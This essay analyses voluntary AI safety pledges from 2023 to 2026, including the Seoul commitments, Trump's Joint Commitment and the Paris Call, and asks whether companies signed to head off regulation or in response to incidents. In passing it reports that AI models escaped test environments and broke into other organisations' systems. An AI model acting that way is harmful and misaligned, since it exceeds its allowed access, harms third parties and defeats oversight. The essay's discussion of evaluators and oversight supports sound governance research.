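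The study also does not compare what the companies did with what they would have done without signing, so it cannot show that the pledge changed anyone's practice. It does show that, for about half of the promises, the public could not tell seventeen months after the first signatures whether the companies had kept them.

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Britain and South Korea brokered the next pledge at a summit in Seoul. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 20 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which required each to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit of February 2025. Unlike the White House pledge, this one set a deadline and required a document whose publication anyone could check.

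The signatories also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Companies from several continents had made a commitment similar to Anthropic's promise to pause, but each chose its own thresholds. Almost none of the frameworks that Stelling, Murray and colleagues later graded specified which capabilities would trigger a pause. The signatories promised to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish (quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, 2025).

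Binding law looked closer in May 2024 than it had a year earlier. On 21 May, the day the first companies signed, the Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval and California's Senate passed SB 1047. Under Biden's order, companies already had to give the US government some information before training their largest models, and many expected a British bill. A developer could reasonably expect to need a safety framework soon anyway, so companies may have signed more to prepare early than to prevent a law.

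Several signatories delivered their frameworks late or not at all. Twenty organisations had signed, but Stelling and colleagues graded only twelve frameworks in 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, missed its own May deadline for finishing it, and published the final version in August.

### What happened after the US dropped its AI order

By the time of the Paris summit, President Trump had revoked Biden's order, which ended its compulsory reporting. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments remained in place. At the summit, politicians talked more about AI's benefits than its risks. If developers had been keeping these promises mainly out of fear of the law, they should have started to neglect them in 2025.

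Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that reports a model's capabilities and test results. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* contrasts this with Google's promise to report such information publicly. Google kept that promise late, publishing the card about three weeks after the launch.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its general promise to pause in February 2026 was more serious. In Seoul, the company had agreed not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, but its new policy promised a delay only under conditions that depended on its rivals. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text let it choose its own thresholds, but the two documents are hard to reconcile.

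Other promises continued, and government testing expanded. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The center is part of the Commerce Department and succeeded the AI Safety Institute. In June, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release (CGTN, 2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, responded that the government needed the power to block dangerous releases.

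Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which the June scheme was meant for, had not seen its details before officials briefed them in August, and that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish those details. A company that was not briefed might have had to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

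Developers had several reasons to cooperate with testing even when they saw little chance of a federal law. The government is a large customer and has classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that developers lack. Sharing a model before launch is also a small burden if the launch goes ahead on schedule. The promises developers fell short on were ones that could delay a release. This suggests that competition and the burden of keeping a promise mattered at least as much as the legal outlook.

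### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Trump brokered his own pledge on 29 September 2026. The White House called it both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is simply the president's preferred term for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which had signed a pledge in 2023.

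The fullest account of the text is by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls:** Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They also make sure that models do not hack into systems.
2. **Internal checks:** A separate team confirms that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
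3. **Outside checks:** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. **Board oversight:** An independent committee of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that they were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

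In their study of the 2023 pledge, Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, suited to the companies making them, and easy for the public to verify. The new pledge is easier to verify, because outsiders can find out whether a company has an auditor and a board committee more easily than whether it "empowers" its safety team. But its four points don't specify how strict the controls must be or how much of an audit the public will see. The pledge also isn't tailored to each company, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as OpenAI.

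Trump called the pledge "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it and that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This may be the group he had in mind.

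Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The FTC was already investigating two of the signatories. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor was checking its controls, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat this as a deceptive practice, whatever the president thought of the pledge. The signatories may therefore have taken on slightly more legal risk than "morally binding" implies.

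President Trump made clear that he did not want a law. On the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and his vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Senators were still negotiating a bill, but Trump could have vetoed it.

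Recent incidents are a better explanation for the timing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models escaped a test environment and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar escapes, and the promise about hacking was an obvious response. Trump and the executives also wanted to calm local opposition to data centres, which had little to do with model safety. According to Trump, the companies agreed to support local schools or reduce energy costs.

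### A substitute for law or a first step

Critics see the Joint Commitment as a way to avoid regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that it "formalizes industry self-regulation" as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on technology and society, told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks. Earlier that month, the Federation of American Scientists had warned in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) that treating voluntary measures as permanent could lead to a decade of unenforceable promises.

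The pledge partly fits the forestalling model. The companies had to change little, because they were already doing some of what it required, and most of the leading US developers joined. But the companies did not need to persuade Trump not to sign a law he already opposed. If they were trying to forestall anyone, it was Congress, the states and the public. Lyon's explanation fits better. He sees government-run voluntary programmes as a sign that binding measures face strong political resistance.

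Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was more favourable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he describes the pledge as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves some questions unanswered. Four days earlier, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he had also argued that a federal AI law could benefit consumers and the industry if it replaced the patchwork of state rules.

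The signatories also left room for a law, writing in the pledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the pledge "a start". By contrast, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

A company can call a pledge a start and then do nothing to bring about the next step, so its lobbying is better evidence than its statements. Anthropic has campaigned for a federal law, and its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists making safety a universal practice "backstopped by law" among the company's aims. OpenAI published a plan in June, a day after Trump's executive order on model testing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plan would write the main state laws, including SB 53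 and the RAISE Act, into federal law and then override the states.

OpenAI's plan would have kept the company's existing duties but let fewer governments add to them. The two companies therefore wanted rather different laws, but both could sign because the sentence about codifying the steps was vague.

If the pledge was meant to stop the campaign for regulation, it had not worked by December. Within ten days of the pledge, Londoño was reviewing a new framework for frontier AI from Senator Maria Cantwell. Eight states sued OpenAI the following week, and California sued in November. The campaign may have been too difficult to stop by then, because the hacks had already alarmed the public.

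### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The promise of independent evaluation has had the most visible follow-through. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of the nonprofit METR were getting access similar to an employee's. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, reports that six people had started, with company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, but METR is free to say whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

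The accord gave Anthropic at most another reason to do this, because the company had already made its plan public. Amodei had promised embedded evaluators in his essay of 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing. On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would test models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic cites both the essay and the White House pledge as background to METR's access.

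Embedded evaluators can compare a company's promises with what its staff do, which the study of the 2023 pledge could not do. They can watch a model during training, talk to employees and follow the decisions about its release. But Anthropic admits that nobody has yet settled what information these evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them.

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it has a commercial interest in public trust in the technology even if it owns no shares.

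METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic in public. Five days after the announcement, it published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

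OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's scheme has more evaluators than Anthropic's, which has only METR, but it is less specific about how deeply they can look.

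By then OpenAI had many reasons to invite scrutiny. It had signed the White House pledge, its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and several states were suing it over what it had told the public about safety. Neely, a former lawyer, argues that an evaluator or a court will eventually test a company's safety claims, and that an evaluator costs less and lets the company choose the timing. On this view, embedding evaluators is a hedge. It also carries the usual risk of creating evidence for plaintiffs.

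Neither company's arrangement shows that the other signatories have kept the pledge, and evaluators cover only one of its four points. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, a precaution the pledge did not require.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

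The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the pledge. Google and Meta had signed the White House pledge six weeks earlier, so they did not object to voluntary commitments in general. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code of Practice, and Google had signed it but criticised it. The two companies may have been wary of adding to their obligations in Europe, or may have seen little benefit in a pledge that the US government had not joined.

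The Paris Call added little to what OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted under the EU code, which covered outside evaluation and incident reports. The companies also agreed to share alerts more widely, but with no deadline. That matters because a warning about an escaped agent is useful to another developer only if it arrives before that developer runs a similar test.

### Whether pledges follow the law or the news

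The table compares the pressures on developers when they signed each pledge.

| Pledge | Outlook for binding law | Recent incidents | Most concrete promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Rising in the US and the EU | No major incident, but prominent warnings | Testing by insiders and outsiders |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Act nearly final, SB 1047 advancing | No major incident | A published framework by February 2025 |
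| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | President opposed, but a Senate bill under negotiation and state laws in force | Models from three signatories had escaped from tests | An outside evaluator and a board committee |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | EU fines available, Democrats about to control Congress | The same run of escapes | Shared alerts about serious incidents |

Developers signed pledges in 2023 and 2024, when a law looked likely and nothing had gone badly wrong. They signed again in September 2026, when the president opposed a law but their models had been breaking into other people's computers. Either the prospect of a law or a series of serious incidents therefore seems to be enough to get developers to sign, which requires little of them. In November 2026 both pressures were strong, yet Google and Meta stayed away, so it also matters who asks.

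The threat of law may matter more for whether companies keep a burdensome promise. Google's late model card and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause both came after the US government had lost interest in regulation. This evidence is weak, because competition between developers had also become much fiercer. Government testing grew over the same period, which suggests that developers will keep a promise without the threat of a law if the burden is small.

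The governments that arranged the pledges also affected their timing. Biden sought a pledge because Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, while Trump sought one because he did not want Congress to pass such a law. Companies agreed in both cases, so it is hard to tell from their signatures alone whether they were preparing for a law or hoping to avoid it.
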